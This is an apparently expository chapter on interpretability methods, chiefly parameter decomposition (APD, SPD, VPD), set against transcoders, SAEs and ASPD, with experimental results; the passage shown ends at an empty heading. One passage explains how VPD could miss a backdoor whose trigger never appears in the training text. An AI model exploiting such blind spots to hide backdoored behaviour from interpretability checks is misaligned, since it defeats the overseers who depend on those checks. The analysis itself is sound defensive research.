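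## How can a model's weights be split into meaningful parts?

Parameter decomposition writes an ordinary model's weights as a sum of parts, without changing the model. It chooses the parts so that only a few matter on any one input, and removing any number of the others barely changes the output. A researcher could then study each part using only the inputs where it matters.

Requiring the parts to sum to the original weights is a weak condition, because infinitely many sets of parts do. The matrix W from before, with rows (3, 5) and (4, 0), is the sum of A, which reads (1, 1) and writes (4, 2), and B, which reads (1, −1) and writes (−1, 2). An input with two equal entries needs only A. Splitting A into two halves would leave the sum unchanged, but that input would then need two parts. If W were kept whole, every input would need only one part, but that part would be as complicated as W.

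In *Interpretability in Parameter Space*, Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues (2025) propose that the parts should add up to the model's weights, that each part should be as simple as possible, and that the model should need as few parts as possible to process each input.

### Two earlier versions

Attribution-based parameter decomposition (APD), a method from Braun and colleagues, treats all of a model's weights as one long vector. Each part is a vector of the same length, so it can extend over several layers. In their example, the weights that store the fact that the sky is blue may be scattered over many neurons and layers, but together they form one direction in the space of all possible weights. Changing the weights along that direction alters the output only when the model uses the fact.

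To find such directions, APD runs the original model and uses gradients to estimate how much each part contributed to the output. It then adds up the k parts with the largest estimates, runs the model again with that sum as its weights, and trains the parts to bring the second output closer to the first. Two other penalties push the sum of all the parts towards the original weights and each part towards a low rank. APD found the known correct parts of three toy models with only small errors.

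Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey (2025), in *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition*, explain why APD is impractical for larger models. Every part takes as much memory as the whole model. The user must choose k without knowing how many parts an input needs. The method works only within a narrow range of settings, and gradients are often a poor guide to what removing a part would do.

Stochastic parameter decomposition (SPD) splits each matrix separately into rank-one subcomponents, which need far less memory. Instead of using k and the gradients, it judges subcomponents by the effect of removing them. A subcomponent is unneeded on an input if removing it, fully or partly, leaves the output unchanged. SPD can't try every possible removal, so it trains a small network for each subcomponent to predict its causal importance, a score from 0 to 1. It then keeps a random fraction of each subcomponent, between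 its score and 1, and trains the subcomponents and the small networks together so that the output still matches the original. A penalty on high scores stops the networks from scoring every subcomponent as essential.

On a toy model that stores five features in two dimensions, SPD used five of its 20 available subcomponents, one for each feature. APD's parts for such models were about 10% too small, while SPD's were within about 3% of the right size. Bushnaq and colleagues then inserted a 2-by-2 matrix that leaves both dimensions unchanged. SPD used two subcomponents for it, the minimum for a matrix of rank two. A transcoder could keep adding latents for such a step, one for each kind of input, but SPD's subcomponents have to add up to the original matrix.

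A harder toy model approximates 100 functions with 50 neurons. SPD split the layer's input matrix into 100 subcomponents, one per function, and its output matrix into 50 that always work together. APD had split the output matrix into 100 parts, which the SPD researchers think was a mistake caused by a bad choice of k. But SPD produced a similar split when its penalty on importance was too high. Bushnaq and colleagues, working on SPD's successor, VPD, found that this splitting largely disappeared once they stopped masks from falling below zero. Researchers can recognise such a mistake in a toy model because they know the right answer, but for a language model they have only indirect signs, such as a poor match with the original output.

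### VPD step by step

Bushnaq and colleagues introduced adversarial parameter decomposition (VPD) in 2026 and applied it to their four-layer language model. Others had used SPD on a single layer of GPT-2 small, but not on a whole language model.

| | APD | SPD | VPD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each part | A vector as large as the model | A rank-one matrix | A rank-one matrix |
| Choice of needed parts | Gradients and a fixed k | Learned importance scores | Learned importance scores |
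| Treatment of the other parts | All removed together | Removed by random amounts | Removed by random and worst-case amounts |
| Original test models | Toy models | Toy models | A language model with 67 million parameters |

VPD writes each weight matrix as

W = u₁v₁ᵀ + u₂v₂ᵀ + … + Δ,

where each subcomponent reads a direction v and writes a direction u. The number of subcomponents can exceed the number of rows or columns in the matrix, as it must if the model computes with many features in superposition. The remainder, Δ, is whatever the subcomponents leave out, so the sum is always exact. Since Δ can have any rank, a lot of computation could hide in it, and VPD penalises its size.

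At each token, a second network called the causal importance function gives every subcomponent a score g between 0 and 1. The remainder always gets 0, because the model should never need it. In SPD, each subcomponent had its own network, whose only input was a single number measuring how strongly the activations matched the subcomponent's read direction. VPD uses one transformer for all the subcomponents and gives it the activations entering all 24 decomposed matrices. The transformer can also use later tokens, which is reasonable because a subcomponent may matter at "there" only if "is" comes next and attends to it.

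The scores limit how far VPD can shrink each subcomponent. It multiplies the subcomponent by a mask

m = g + (1 − g)r,

where r can be any number from 0 to 1. With g = 1 the mask is always 1, with g = 0.4 it lies between 0.4 and 1, and with g = 0 it can take any value from 0 to 1. In the example with A and B, the input (1, 1) gives (8, 4) whatever the mask on B, so B can have a score of 0. On the input (1, 0), shrinking B by half changes the output from (3, 4) to (3.5, 3), so B needs a score of 1.

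Finally, VPD runs the language model with the masked weights and measures the KL divergence between its predictions and the original's. It adjusts the subcomponents and the importance function together to reduce a weighted sum of five losses:

| Loss | What it penalises |
|---|---|
| Remainder | The squared size of Δ |
| Random reconstruction | Changes in the output when r is random |
| Adversarial reconstruction | Changes in the output when r is chosen to do the most damage |
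| Importance | The sum of g^p over subcomponents and tokens |
| Frequency | Subcomponents that are important on many tokens |

The exponent p falls from 2 to 0.4 during training. At p = 2, a score of 0.1 adds only 0.01 to the importance loss, but at p = 0.4 it adds about 0.4. By the end, small scores add a lot to the loss relative to their size, so training pushes them towards zero.

### Parts that cancel

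A simpler method would remove all the unneeded parts at once and check that the output stays the same. But it could treat two important parts as unneeded if their effects cancel. Suppose one part adds 5 to a token's score and another subtracts 5. Removing both changes nothing, but removing only one shifts the score by 5. VPD requires the output to stay the same whichever of the unneeded parts are removed, so it has to mark both parts as important.

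Bushnaq and colleagues give a more extreme example of what the simpler test would allow. Their example has one part for each text in the training data, which produces the right output on that text, and one last part that makes the total equal the original weights. Each text needs only one part, but the result is a lookup table that reveals nothing about how the model works. It passes the simpler test, which removes all the parts a text doesn't need together, but fails a test that can leave some of them in, because they disturb the output.

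Allowing any combination also lets researchers merge explanations. If one set of parts explains the model's behaviour on one text and another set explains it on a second, the two sets together should still give the right output on both. In principle, researchers could keep merging explanations until they cover the whole model.

Random masks are a weak test of this requirement when there are many parts. If half of 200 supposedly unimportant subcomponents add 0.1 to a token's score and the other half subtract 0.1, their contributions mostly cancel under random masks, and the score typically shifts by about 0.4. An adversary can keep all the positive ones and remove all the negative ones, which shifts the score by 10 and multiplies the token's odds by about 22,000. When Bushnaq and colleagues trained a decomposition with random masks alone, an adversary could find masks that made the reconstruction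 worse than random.

VPD's adversary is an optimiser that changes r in small steps to increase the error. During training, it takes three steps on each batch of text and carries its settings over to the next batch. For evaluation, it starts over and takes more steps, but must use the same settings for every text in the batch.

Without that restriction, the adversary would be too strict. The 200 small contributions might be ordinary interference from circuits that the model isn't using, and an explanation could reasonably omit those circuits. An adversary that tunes its masks to one text can line up all the interference in the same direction. But someone who removes knowledge of biology from a model applies one mask to every input, and that mask is very unlikely to match the interference on any particular text. Bushnaq and colleagues therefore want the adversary to find faults that affect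 many texts at once.

Their study of closing brackets shows how much the choice of test matters. After "< u , v", the model gives ">" a probability of 0.547. They searched for a small set of subcomponents that still predicts ">" when the others are masked by their importance scores, and found one with 14. That set failed completely when an adversary set the masks. A search with adversarial masks kept far more subcomponents, including 162 for the model's weaker prediction of ">" directly after "u". The smaller set shows some of the main pathways but, like Drori's pruned circuits, not the whole mechanism.

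### Several circuits in one subcomponent

Limiting each subcomponent to rank one doesn't guarantee that it does only one job. In a theoretical construction called ping pong superposition, 64 circuits share layers of only 21 neurons, and only one circuit is active at a time. The circuits form groups of eight that have the same input neurons or the same output neurons. If eight circuits all write the direction u, their sum is

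uv₁ᵀ + uv₂ᵀ + … + uv₈ᵀ = u(v₁ + v₂ + … + v₈)ᵀ,

which is again a rank-one matrix. VPD could represent all eight circuits by one subcomponent, and the importance loss gives it no reason to separate them. Suppose each circuit is active on 125 tokens in a batch. One shared subcomponent is then important on 1,000 tokens, and eight separate ones are important on 125 tokens each, so both options cost 1,000.

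The frequency loss breaks the tie in favour of separate subcomponents. For a subcomponent whose importance adds up to s over the batch, the loss is proportional to s × log₂(1 + s), which is about 9,970 for the shared subcomponent and about 6,980 for the eight separate ones combined. Bushnaq and colleagues added this loss after noticing that, in practice, some subcomponents seemed to take part in two unrelated computations, one when the activations pointed along the read direction and the other when they pointed the opposite way.

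They also give a theoretical reason for the logarithm. An error in a frequently used subcomponent affects more tokens, so describing the subcomponent accurately enough takes more bits. They arrived at the formula largely by trial, though, and aren't confident it is the best choice.

The frequency loss can separate circuits only if the network's weights are the sum of the circuits' weights. If two circuits share a weight, as in the doubling network of Olah and colleagues, VPD would have to keep them in one subcomponent.

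### A decomposed language model

Bushnaq and colleagues decomposed all the attention and MLP matrices in their model, but not the embedding and unembedding matrices. VPD started with 38,912 subcomponents, of which about 10,000 stayed alive, meaning their average causal importance was above one in a million. The model uses an average of 205 of these per token, or 2.1%. Those 205 contain at most about 790,000 numbers, compared with 28 million in the decomposed matrices.

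The first layer has 3,709 live subcomponents and the second only 848. The second layer's 768-by-768 query matrix has just 15, so their sum has a rank of at most 15 out of a possible 768. According to the importance scores, the rest of that matrix hardly ever matters.

The match with the original model depends on how much they removed. To make the losses easier to interpret, Bushnaq and colleagues also report the share of the original model's training compute at which it had reached the same loss:

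| What remains, without the remainder | Loss | Pretraining compute recovered |
|---|---|---|
| Original model, for comparison | 2.71 | 100% |
| All subcomponents | 2.72 | 82% |
| Random masks | 2.84 | 27% |
| Only subcomponents with importance above 0 | 2.94 | 12% |
| Each subcomponent multiplied by its importance | 2.99 | 9% |
| Only subcomponents with importance above 0.5 | 3.02 | 8% |

The subcomponents together perform almost as well as the original, so the remainder contributes little. But the subcomponents that VPD scores as unimportant do matter somewhat when taken together. Keeping only the subcomponents with a score above zero raises the loss by 0.23, which makes the correct token about 20% less probable on average. Random masks do less damage because they leave about half of each unneeded subcomponent in place.

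Bushnaq and colleagues say that training directly on the lower rows would give almost perfect scores, but those scores would mean little because the lookup table passes the same test. They consider robustness to the adversary the most important measure, and the decomposition is much weaker on it. The KL divergence from the original is 0.83 after 20 adversarial steps, 3.8 after 80 and 25 after 160. For comparison, giving every token in the vocabulary the same probability would produce a divergence of at most 10.8.

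So some combinations of supposedly unneeded subcomponents can ruin the model's predictions. An adversary with 160 steps may be exploiting interference or may have found real errors in the decomposition, and we can't tell which from these numbers.

Many of the subcomponents appear to have recognisable roles. In the second layer, one key subcomponent responds to the word "it", another to punctuation and brackets, and a value subcomponent to "and", "or" and "but". A language model wrote short labels for 10,000 subcomponents, using up to 30 passages for each. Some labels left out patterns that the researchers noticed, such as the way two query subcomponents respond mainly to the tokens right after the start of a text.

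### Attention spread over several heads

Tracing methods based on neurons or transcoders usually hold attention patterns fixed. VPD splits query and key matrices like any others, so it can help explain why a head attends to a token. In each head, the attention score is a sum over pairs of one query subcomponent and one key subcomponent. If x is the residual stream vector at the current token and y the one at the earlier token, a pair contributes

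(v_Q · x) × (u_Q · R u_K) × (v_K · y).

The outer factors measure how strongly the two tokens match the read directions. The middle factor comes from the weights and includes R, the rotation that depends on the distance between the tokens. The second layer has 15 live query subcomponents and 48 live key subcomponents, which form 720 pairs. This is manageable compared with the 2.5 billion entries in a table of all token pairs, though each subcomponent pair has a different strength at each distance and in each of the six heads.

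The middle factor isn't quite enough to tell whether a pair increases or decreases attention. Reversing both u and v leaves a subcomponent unchanged, because the two minus signs cancel, but reverses the sign of the middle factor. Bushnaq and colleagues choose the sign by checking whether each subcomponent's read is positive or negative on average on the tokens where it is important. They admit that this is a slight cheat, since they call the measure "static" and otherwise compute it from the weights.

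They used the measure to study attention to the previous token. One head in the second layer puts about 60% of its attention there, and researchers would normally call it the previous-token head. But several other heads in the layer also attend to recent tokens. A single pair of subcomponents seems largely responsible for this attention. The query subcomponent is important on 96.7% of tokens and the key subcomponent on 99.8%. In several heads, the pair interacts strongly at short distances and weakly or negatively at longer ones.

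An ablation supports that account. Removing the query subcomponent sharply reduced attention to recent tokens in every head that had attended strongly to them, while removing any other query subcomponent had no visible effect. Analysing the heads one at a time would have meant describing the same behaviour several times.

Some of this result follows from the method. VPD splits the query matrix for all six heads together, so a subcomponent can span several heads by default, and one shared by all six adds less to the importance loss than six separate ones. But heads can share a subcomponent only if they read the same direction, and the ablation shows that they depend on that direction.

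Bushnaq and colleagues also tested whether the heads copy the same information. The directions that different heads read overlapped about as much as those of random matrices, or slightly less. One head can read at most 128 of the stream's 768 dimensions, so several heads attending to the same token could copy more of its content than one head could. The researchers describe this evidence as weak.

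The same query subcomponent also interacts with the key subcomponent for punctuation. This pair raises attention to earlier commas, full stops and line breaks, at short range in some heads and at long range in another.

A more selective query subcomponent reads a strong signal on "is", "seems" and similar verbs, but it is usually important only after "it", "there" or "here". This is because it interacts mainly with two key subcomponents, one for "it" and one that responds most strongly to "there", so in "she is" it has nothing to attend to. The match is crude, because a verb can attend to an unrelated "it" in an earlier sentence. As this example shows, a subcomponent can read a strong signal and still have no effect on the output, which is why Bushnaq and colleagues keep causal importance separate from the strength of a read.

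### Editing emoticons by hand

If subcomponents are the right parts, someone should be able to change a behaviour by changing one of them. Bushnaq and colleagues tried to make their model complete every emoticon as a surprised face, ":o". They found six subcomponents in the third layer's MLP output matrix that respond to the first character of an emoticon and hardly at all to the same character elsewhere. This selectivity matters because colons also appear in ordinary text, so a rule that replaces whatever follows a colon wouldn't work.

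They chose one of the six subcomponents, kept its read direction v, and replaced its write direction with the unembedding direction for "o", scaled by a number α. The subcomponent's read is negative on emoticons, so the replacement has a minus sign to raise the score for "o". The change is a rank-one addition to the model's own matrix, so the edited model needs no extra components when it runs.

For comparison, they trained LoRA adapters for the same matrix to predict "o" after the start of an emoticon while changing other predictions as little as possible. They measured side effects in two ways, on the 20 tokens on either side of an emoticon and on unrelated tokens throughout the dataset:

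| LoRA training examples | Side effects near emoticons | Side effects elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | LoRA better than the hand edit | Hand edit better |
| 947 | LoRA better | LoRA better |

So ordinary fine-tuning worked better than the hand edit when it had enough data. But ten examples are very few, and the researchers used the subcomponent to find the emoticons for the LoRA training. They suggest that hand edits may be useful where labelled examples are hard to get or where people want to understand the change. They also expect better results from a write direction that avoids disturbing the last layer, which lies between the edit and the output.

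The edit required no further training, but producing the decomposition with VPD took about 13 billion tokens of training data, compared with fewer than 40,000 in the 947 LoRA examples. That much training makes sense only if people use the same decomposition for many purposes. Bushnaq and colleagues also say they cherry-picked the task because the model had a few subcomponents devoted to emoticons. The edit shows that a subcomponent can be useful for changing the native weights, but not how often a suitable one exists.

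### What still comes from data

A learned approximation can compute something different from the model, which was the argument for using native parameters. VPD largely avoids this problem because every combination of its subcomponents is a possible setting of the original weights, with the original activation functions between the layers. Bushnaq and colleagues argue that this requires fewer assumptions about the form of the computation than a transcoder does, since a transcoder's designer has to choose a new architecture that may not suit the model.

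But the weights alone don't determine the parts. Suppose that W receives only multiples of (1, 1) and (1, −1). The best parts are then A and B, because each input needs just one of them. If it receives only multiples of (1, 0) and (0, 1), a better choice is C, which reads (1, 0) and writes (3, 4), and D, which reads (0, 1) and writes (5, 0). Both pairs add up to exactly the same W:

| Input | Parts needed from A and B | Parts needed from C and D |
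|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) | A | C and D |
| (1, −1) | B | C and D |
| (1, 0) | A and B | C |
| (0, 1) | A and B | D |

The lookup table is a stronger example of the same point, since one extra part can make any collection add up to the original weights. The requirement that unneeded parts can be removed is what rules out bad decompositions, and VPD can test this only on text.

VPD can therefore miss a backdoor whose trigger never occurs in the text, just as Turner and colleagues' effectiveness scores can. Nothing in the text would require VPD to give the backdoor's weights their own subcomponent, so they could end up in the remainder or in subcomponents that count as dead. The sum would still include these weights, which a transcoder doesn't guarantee, but nothing would draw attention to them. Bushnaq and colleagues suggest applying VPD to the difference between a fine-tuned model and its base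 model, which might help if the fine-tuning data were available.

The importance scores also come from a large learned network, called the causal importance function. Going by its published dimensions, it has about 540 million weights, roughly eight times as many as the model it helps to explain, and nobody has decomposed it. But researchers can test a score without knowing how the network computed it. If a subcomponent is scored as unimportant on a given token, they can remove it and check whether the model's output changes.

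The choice of subcomponents also varies between training runs. Bushnaq and colleagues decomposed the same model with different random seeds and paired each subcomponent with its closest counterpart in another run. The average cosine similarity was 0.48 for write directions, 0.52 for read directions, and 0.28 for whole rank-one matrices. The 0.28 is well above the 0.01 for whole matrices at the start of training, but far from agreement. Critics of SAEs treat similar disagreement as a sign that SAEs don't find the model's own features, and the same standard should apply to these decompositions.

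The researchers reply that a network may have many equally good decompositions, and that faithfulness to its mechanisms probably matters more than agreement between seeds. That could be true, but it would mean giving up on finding one correct list of mechanisms. The number of subcomponents in regular use is more stable than their directions. It stayed at about 6,500 to 7,000 when the number available was varied from half to four times the usual amount.

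### Unfinished parts of the method

Nobody yet knows how robust a decomposition has to be. Bushnaq and colleagues propose, as a practical standard, that it should withstand the removals people are likely to make, on the inputs they care about. A few failures on odd combinations of removals might then be tolerable. This standard seems sensible for someone making a known edit, but less so for safety work, where the input that matters may be one nobody thought of. Bushnaq and colleagues believe a better adversary could make decompositions much more robust.

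A set of subcomponents also isn't yet an explanation. Bushnaq and colleagues draw graphs of how strongly one subcomponent influences another, but these graphs don't contain enough information to compute the output because they leave out how subcomponents combine at the activation functions. Two subcomponents that feed the same neuron can have a joint effect that neither has alone, as two features can. A preliminary analysis suggests that these interactions may be simpler than the worst case, but the researchers don't consider it firm evidence.

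The researchers also have no general measure of how simple a subcomponent is. They use the rank limit and the frequency loss as substitutes, but there may be other ways for a rank-one matrix to do several jobs. When a mechanism spans several matrices, someone also has to group its subcomponents. VPD's method groups subcomponents that are important at the same token, so it can miss an induction head, whose query and key subcomponents may work at different tokens. The researchers rarely used the groups because they could usually understand single subcomponents without them.

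Applying VPD to another model takes a lot of tuning. Bushnaq and colleagues list six settings that usually need adjusting. The weight of the importance loss and the two learning rates, one for VPD and one for the adversary, need the most work. Larger models will probably need a larger importance function and may need more adversarial steps. A model with 67 million parameters is tiny by current standards, and the researchers name scaling as a priority. Decomposing a model only for a chosen subset of its data would reduce the computation, but it would recover only the subcomponents relevant to that subset.

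## How do the two views compare when tested side by side?

A transcoder latent and a VPD subcomponent are different kinds of object, so comparing them requires deciding what to count. An ordinary transcoder latent replaces part of a whole MLP layer, while a subcomponent belongs to one of the layer's two matrices. In the four-layer model of Bushnaq and colleagues, an ordinary latent has 1,536 numbers, 768 in its encoder vector and 768 in its decoder vector. A subcomponent of an MLP matrix has 3,840 numbers, 768 in one vector and 3,072 in the other. A cross-layer latent in the first layer also has 3,840, because it has a separate decoder vector for each of the four layers.

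What people count can determine which method looks sparser. Suppose a token needs 16 transcoder latents in an MLP layer, or 10 subcomponents in each of the layer's two matrices:

| Measure of sparsity | Transcoder | VPD |
|---|---|---|
| Active parts per transcoder or per matrix | 16 | 10 |
| Active parts per MLP layer | 16 | 20 |
| Numbers contained in the active parts | 24,576 | 76,800 |

Bushnaq and colleagues report three measures of sparsity. VPD is sparser by the measure in the top row and less sparse by the other two.

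The methods also have different training goals. Transcoders usually learn to match each layer's output, whereas VPD learns to preserve the model's final predictions. A test that scores final predictions therefore favours VPD, and one that scores activations favours transcoders.

### Good predictions from few active parts

For their main comparison, Bushnaq and colleagues replaced all four MLP layers at once and measured how much the model's loss rose. The transcoders had dictionaries of about 4,000 or 32,000 latents, with an average of 8 to 64 active per token. At equal sparsity, VPD raised the loss less than both ordinary per-layer transcoders and cross-layer transcoders, under every measure of sparsity they used. However, VPD trained on about 13 billion tokens, while the transcoders trained on 500 million.

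To remove the difference in goals, the researchers trained new transcoders to preserve the final predictions. VPD's lead then disappeared. In one test, per-layer transcoders with 16 active latents raised the loss by about 0.23, compared with about 0.42 for VPD.

But these end-to-end transcoders worked well only under the conditions they had trained in. When transcoders replace every MLP layer, each one can receive the input that the original model would have produced, which is the clean-input test. Or it can receive an input that already contains the errors of earlier transcoders, which is the error-propagating test. The numbers below are increases in loss:

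| Method | Error-propagating test | Clean-input test |
|---|---|---|
| Per-layer transcoders trained with propagated errors | 0.32 at best | 1.6 to 2.2 |
| Per-layer transcoders trained with clean inputs | 2.9 to 3.5 | 0.18 at best |
| VPD | 0.32 to 0.42 | 0.32 to 0.42 |

An increase of 3 makes the correct token about 20 times less probable on average. (VPD's increase here is larger than the 0.23 it showed when masks applied to all 24 matrices, so the two evaluations must differ in some other way.)

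Bushnaq and colleagues conclude that the end-to-end transcoders learn to correct one another's errors instead of imitating their own layers. Suppose a layer should add 10 to some quantity and its transcoder adds only 9. A later transcoder trained with this error can learn to add the missing 1 along with its own layer's contribution. The total is then right, but the later transcoder may still add 1 when its input is already correct. VPD is steadier because its training covers many combinations of masked and unmasked matrices, and because every masked version of the model keeps the original architecture.

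The result counts against end-to-end training more than against transcoders in general. Transcoders trained on the final predictions while replacing only one layer at a time were less brittle, raising the loss by 0.13 to 0.19 when they replaced one layer and by 0.56 to 0.99 when they replaced all four. Transcoders can give better predictions than VPD if they are always used in the setting they were trained in, but removing parts in new combinations requires a method whose accuracy changes little from one setting to another.

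### Coherent examples

A part that predicts well may still be hard to understand. Intruder detection is a common measure of readability. A language model reads several passages on which a part is active and one on which it isn't, and must pick out the odd one. The intruder is easy to find if the other passages have something obvious in common. With five passages in total, guessing succeeds 20% of the time.

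Bushnaq and colleagues counted a VPD subcomponent as active if its causal importance was high enough. With a threshold of 0.1, VPD subcomponents scored about as well as latents from layerwise-trained transcoders and better than latents from end-to-end transcoders. With no threshold, they scored much worse, because the examples then included many tokens on which a subcomponent hardly mattered. Ignoring low causal importance seems fair, since dropping every subcomponent below 0.1 raises the loss by only 0.01 more than dropping those at zero.

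Like automatic explanations, which scored well even for SAEs trained on random networks, this test can't show that the model computes with a part.

### Splitting one part into many

A larger dictionary can improve a transcoder's scores by replacing one broad latent with several narrow ones, which researchers call feature splitting. A latent for commas might split into separate latents for commas in lists, dates and addresses. In the extreme case, each training text gets its own latent, and the dictionary only memorises the data.

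VPD uses about 6,500 to 7,000 subcomponents however many are available, and its sparsity and reconstruction hardly change either. When Bushnaq and colleagues enlarged the transcoders' dictionaries, the number of live latents grew almost in proportion.

VPD discourages splitting because the output has to stay correct whichever combination of unneeded parts is removed. For example, a matrix that passes every vector in a plane through unchanged can be built from two subcomponents, but most inputs need both. If the inputs lie along ten lines spaced 18 degrees apart, ten subcomponents could each read and write one of those directions, and each input would need only one of them to give exactly the right output. But the ten together multiply every vector in the plane by 5, so the remainder has to subtract four times the vector to keep the sum correct. An adversary that keeps all ten and removes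 the remainder makes the output five times as large as it should be. A transcoder is not tested this way, so splitting is not penalized.

A second check counted how many close matches each latent or subcomponent had in a larger version, where a close match meant a cosine above 0.5 between write directions. In the per-layer transcoder with 4,000 latents, 57.0% of the latents had more than one close match in the 32,000-latent version. For VPD, only 2.7% of the subcomponents in the smallest run had more than one in the largest. This check is biased towards VPD because VPD's write directions match poorly even between runs of the same size, so many subcomponents probably have no close match at all. The steady number of live subcomponents is better evidence than this check.

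The same low agreement looks different next to the transcoders' figures:

| Parts | Average cosine with the best match in another run |
|---|---|
| Per-layer transcoders, trained layer by layer | 0.81 |
| Cross-layer transcoders, trained layer by layer | 0.61 |
| VPD, read directions | 0.52 |
| VPD, write directions | 0.48 |
| Per-layer transcoders, trained end to end | 0.44 |
| Cross-layer transcoders, trained end to end | 0.35 |

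Agreement between runs seems to depend more on the training goal than on whether the parts are latents or subcomponents. Matching every layer's output gives training a detailed target, while many different sets of parts can preserve the final prediction equally well. Ordinary transcoders are clearly more reproducible than VPD, which matters to anyone who wants to build on a published list of parts.

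### A model with known parts

None of these measures shows whether a part is correct. To check that, researchers need a language model whose parts they already know. Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina presented one in *Sparse Transformer* in October 2026. It has five layers and was trained on simple children's stories. Each MLP layer has 8,192 neurons, but only the eight with the largest activations contribute to the layer's output on any token. That output is therefore exactly a sum of eight known vectors, each multiplied by a positive number.

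The neurons are also fairly easy to understand. One responds to the lesson at the end of a story, another to loud noises. Given a short description of a neuron, a language model could, 87% of the time, tell passages that activate it from passages that don't. It was right 61% of the time for neurons from an ordinary model with the same loss, and guessing would give 50%. For most prompts the researchers tried, about a dozen neurons were enough to reproduce a confident prediction.

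The researchers then trained an SAE and a transcoder on the middle layer. The SAE learned to reconstruct the layer's output from that output, while the transcoder learned to predict it from the layer's input. Both had 8,192 latents with eight active, like the layer itself. The transcoder's error was 0.01 and the SAE's was 0.038. For each neuron's true write direction, they found the closest decoder vector. The average cosine similarity was 0.709 for the transcoder and 0.465 for the SAE.

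The transcoder won in every variation they tried, each with three random seeds:

| Training | Transcoder's error | SAE's error | Transcoder's match | SAE's match |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 active latents | 0.009 | 0.036 | 0.709 | 0.464 |
| 4 active latents | 0.024 | 0.068 | 0.661 | 0.378 |
| 16 active latents | 0.007 | 0.025 | 0.720 | 0.469 |
| 8 active on average over a batch | 0.010 | 0.045 | 0.701 | 0.411 |
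| 8 active, with nested dictionaries | 0.036 | 0.053 | 0.559 | 0.365 |

This is surprising because the SAE had the easier task. It received the same vector it had to reproduce, and that vector was a sparse sum of exactly the kind SAEs assume. The correct dictionary was available, yet the SAE learned a different one. A transcoder must predict from the input which neurons will be active. A dictionary that merely describes the outputs conveniently is less likely to succeed at this, because each latent must also activate for the right inputs.

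The experiment supports, in a model trained on real text, the Apollo researchers' claim that the activations at one point in a network don't contain enough information to find the model's own parts. Adding the layer's input supplies some of the missing information without examining the weights. But this layer suits a transcoder unusually well because it is built almost exactly like one, whereas an ordinary MLP layer has many neurons active at once and a different activation function. Changing the number of active latents reduces the advantage this gives the transcoder but doesn't remove it.

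Even in these conditions the transcoder was far from perfect, since a cosine of 0.709 corresponds to an angle of about 45 degrees. The best of 8,192 random directions in this 256-dimensional space would have a cosine of about 0.24, so the transcoder had clearly learned something about the neurons, but its 1% error did not mean that it had found them. In this test, the native weights show the neurons directly.

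Nobody can do this in an ordinary model, and a further experiment shows why. The three researchers trained a dense MLP layer with 1,024 neurons to imitate the sparse one. Each dense neuron drew 80% of its associations from about 150 sparse neurons. One dense neuron, for instance, combined sparse neurons for body parts, for verbs after "they" and for expressions of time. The dense neurons' weights were roughly weighted averages of the corresponding sparse neurons' weights, with an average cosine of 0.60 across the layer, compared with 0.15 for a shuffled control. The native weights of the dense layer therefore still contain traces of the sparse neurons, but mixed together.

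Such a layer would be a good test for parameter decomposition, which is meant to separate mixtures of this kind, but the experiments didn't include VPD. Interpreting the result would need some care, because the dense layer might compute the same outputs differently from the sparse neurons, and then those neurons wouldn't be the right answer.

### Learning features and weight components together

If a layer's input and output are more informative together, the next step is to add the weights. Cao, Pruinelli and Thai's *Weights Read and Write Features* proposes activation-supported parameter decomposition (ASPD), which learns activation features and rank-one weight components at the same time. Like the effectiveness scores for virtual weights, ASPD combines weights with data, but it does so while learning the features and components.

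VPD chooses among the possible decompositions of a matrix by requiring that unneeded parts be removable. Cao and colleagues instead want each component to have a clear relation to a few features, and they define that relation by intervention. If the features come after the matrix, a component's write effect on a feature is how much removing the component changes the feature's activation. If the features come before the matrix, the read effect is how much removing the feature changes the component's activity. In a good decomposition, nearly all of these effects would be zero.

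Measuring them during training is out of the question. With 36,864 components and as many features, there are about 1.4 billion pairs to test at every step. ASPD instead pairs each component with one feature from the start and gives the two a shared switch, or gate:

1. An encoder turns the residual stream vector r into a long list of numbers, of which an average of 32 per token are positive.
2. A decoder uses the list to rebuild r, as in an SAE, so each entry acts as the activation of a feature.
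3. Each positive entry also switches on the weight component with the same number. The component reads the matrix's input x along a direction v and writes a direction u.

Training reduces the sum of two errors,

‖Wx − Σ g(v · x)u‖² + ‖r − r̂‖²,

where the sum runs over all components, g is 1 for components that are switched on and 0 for the rest, and r̂ is the rebuilt vector. The left-hand error makes the active components reproduce the output of the matrix W. The right-hand error keeps the features close to what the activations contain.

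ASPD's gate works on one token at a time. *Decomposition of Small Transformer Models* (2025), which adapts SPD to models that process text, illustrates the drawback with the example "Sat by the river bank, the bank manager". The second "bank" probably matters more than the first for predictions at "manager", but a function that considers each token separately may have to give both the same importance. This doesn't hurt the gate's training, because the gate only has to help reproduce the matrix's output at each token. But an active gate doesn't show whether the component affected a later prediction, which VPD's importance scores are meant to measure.

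### Is a transcoder a parameter decomposition?

Cao and colleagues also argue that a transcoder is a special case of their method. If we drop the right-hand error, give the encoder x as input, and use the same vector for encoding and for reading, then a component adds (v · x)u to the output when v · x is positive and is inactive otherwise. A transcoder latent does the same, with v as its encoder vector and u as its decoder vector. On this view, every active latent applies a rank-one matrix, and a transcoder trained on the input and output of W decomposes W.

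The algebra is right, but it leaves out the founding requirement of parameter decomposition, that the parts add up to the model's weights. Neither the transcoder nor ASPD has to satisfy it. Their components only have to give the right outputs on the training text. Suppose the matrix W from earlier, with rows (3, 5) and (4, 0), is trained only on inputs whose two entries are equal. Training then doesn't favour piece A, which reads (1, 1) and writes (4, 2), over a component that reads (2, 0) and writes (4, 2), because both give (8, 4) on the input (1, 1). They differ on the input (1, 0), where A gives (4, 2), the new component gives (8, 4), and the correct output is (3, 4).

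This transcoder also imitates a single matrix, whereas an ordinary one imitates a whole MLP layer, including its activation function. The argument therefore doesn't show that ordinary transcoders describe a model's native weights. It does show that the two families of methods differ more in the conditions their parts must meet than in the form of those parts.

Cao and colleagues tried adding VPD's conditions to the transcoder. Requiring the components to tolerate random removals lowered the transcoder's intruder detection score from 0.54 to 0.18 on a matrix from GPT-2 small, and from 0.60 to 0.22 on one from Alibaba's Qwen-3-8B. They left the conditions out of ASPD, though they still think tolerance to removal could make components easier to edit independently. If the conflict between readable and removable components is general, it would be a serious problem for VPD. But Bushnaq and colleagues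 found components that were both readable and removable in their small model, so the conflict may instead come from the difficulty of adding the requirement to a method designed without it.

### The indirect-object circuit in components

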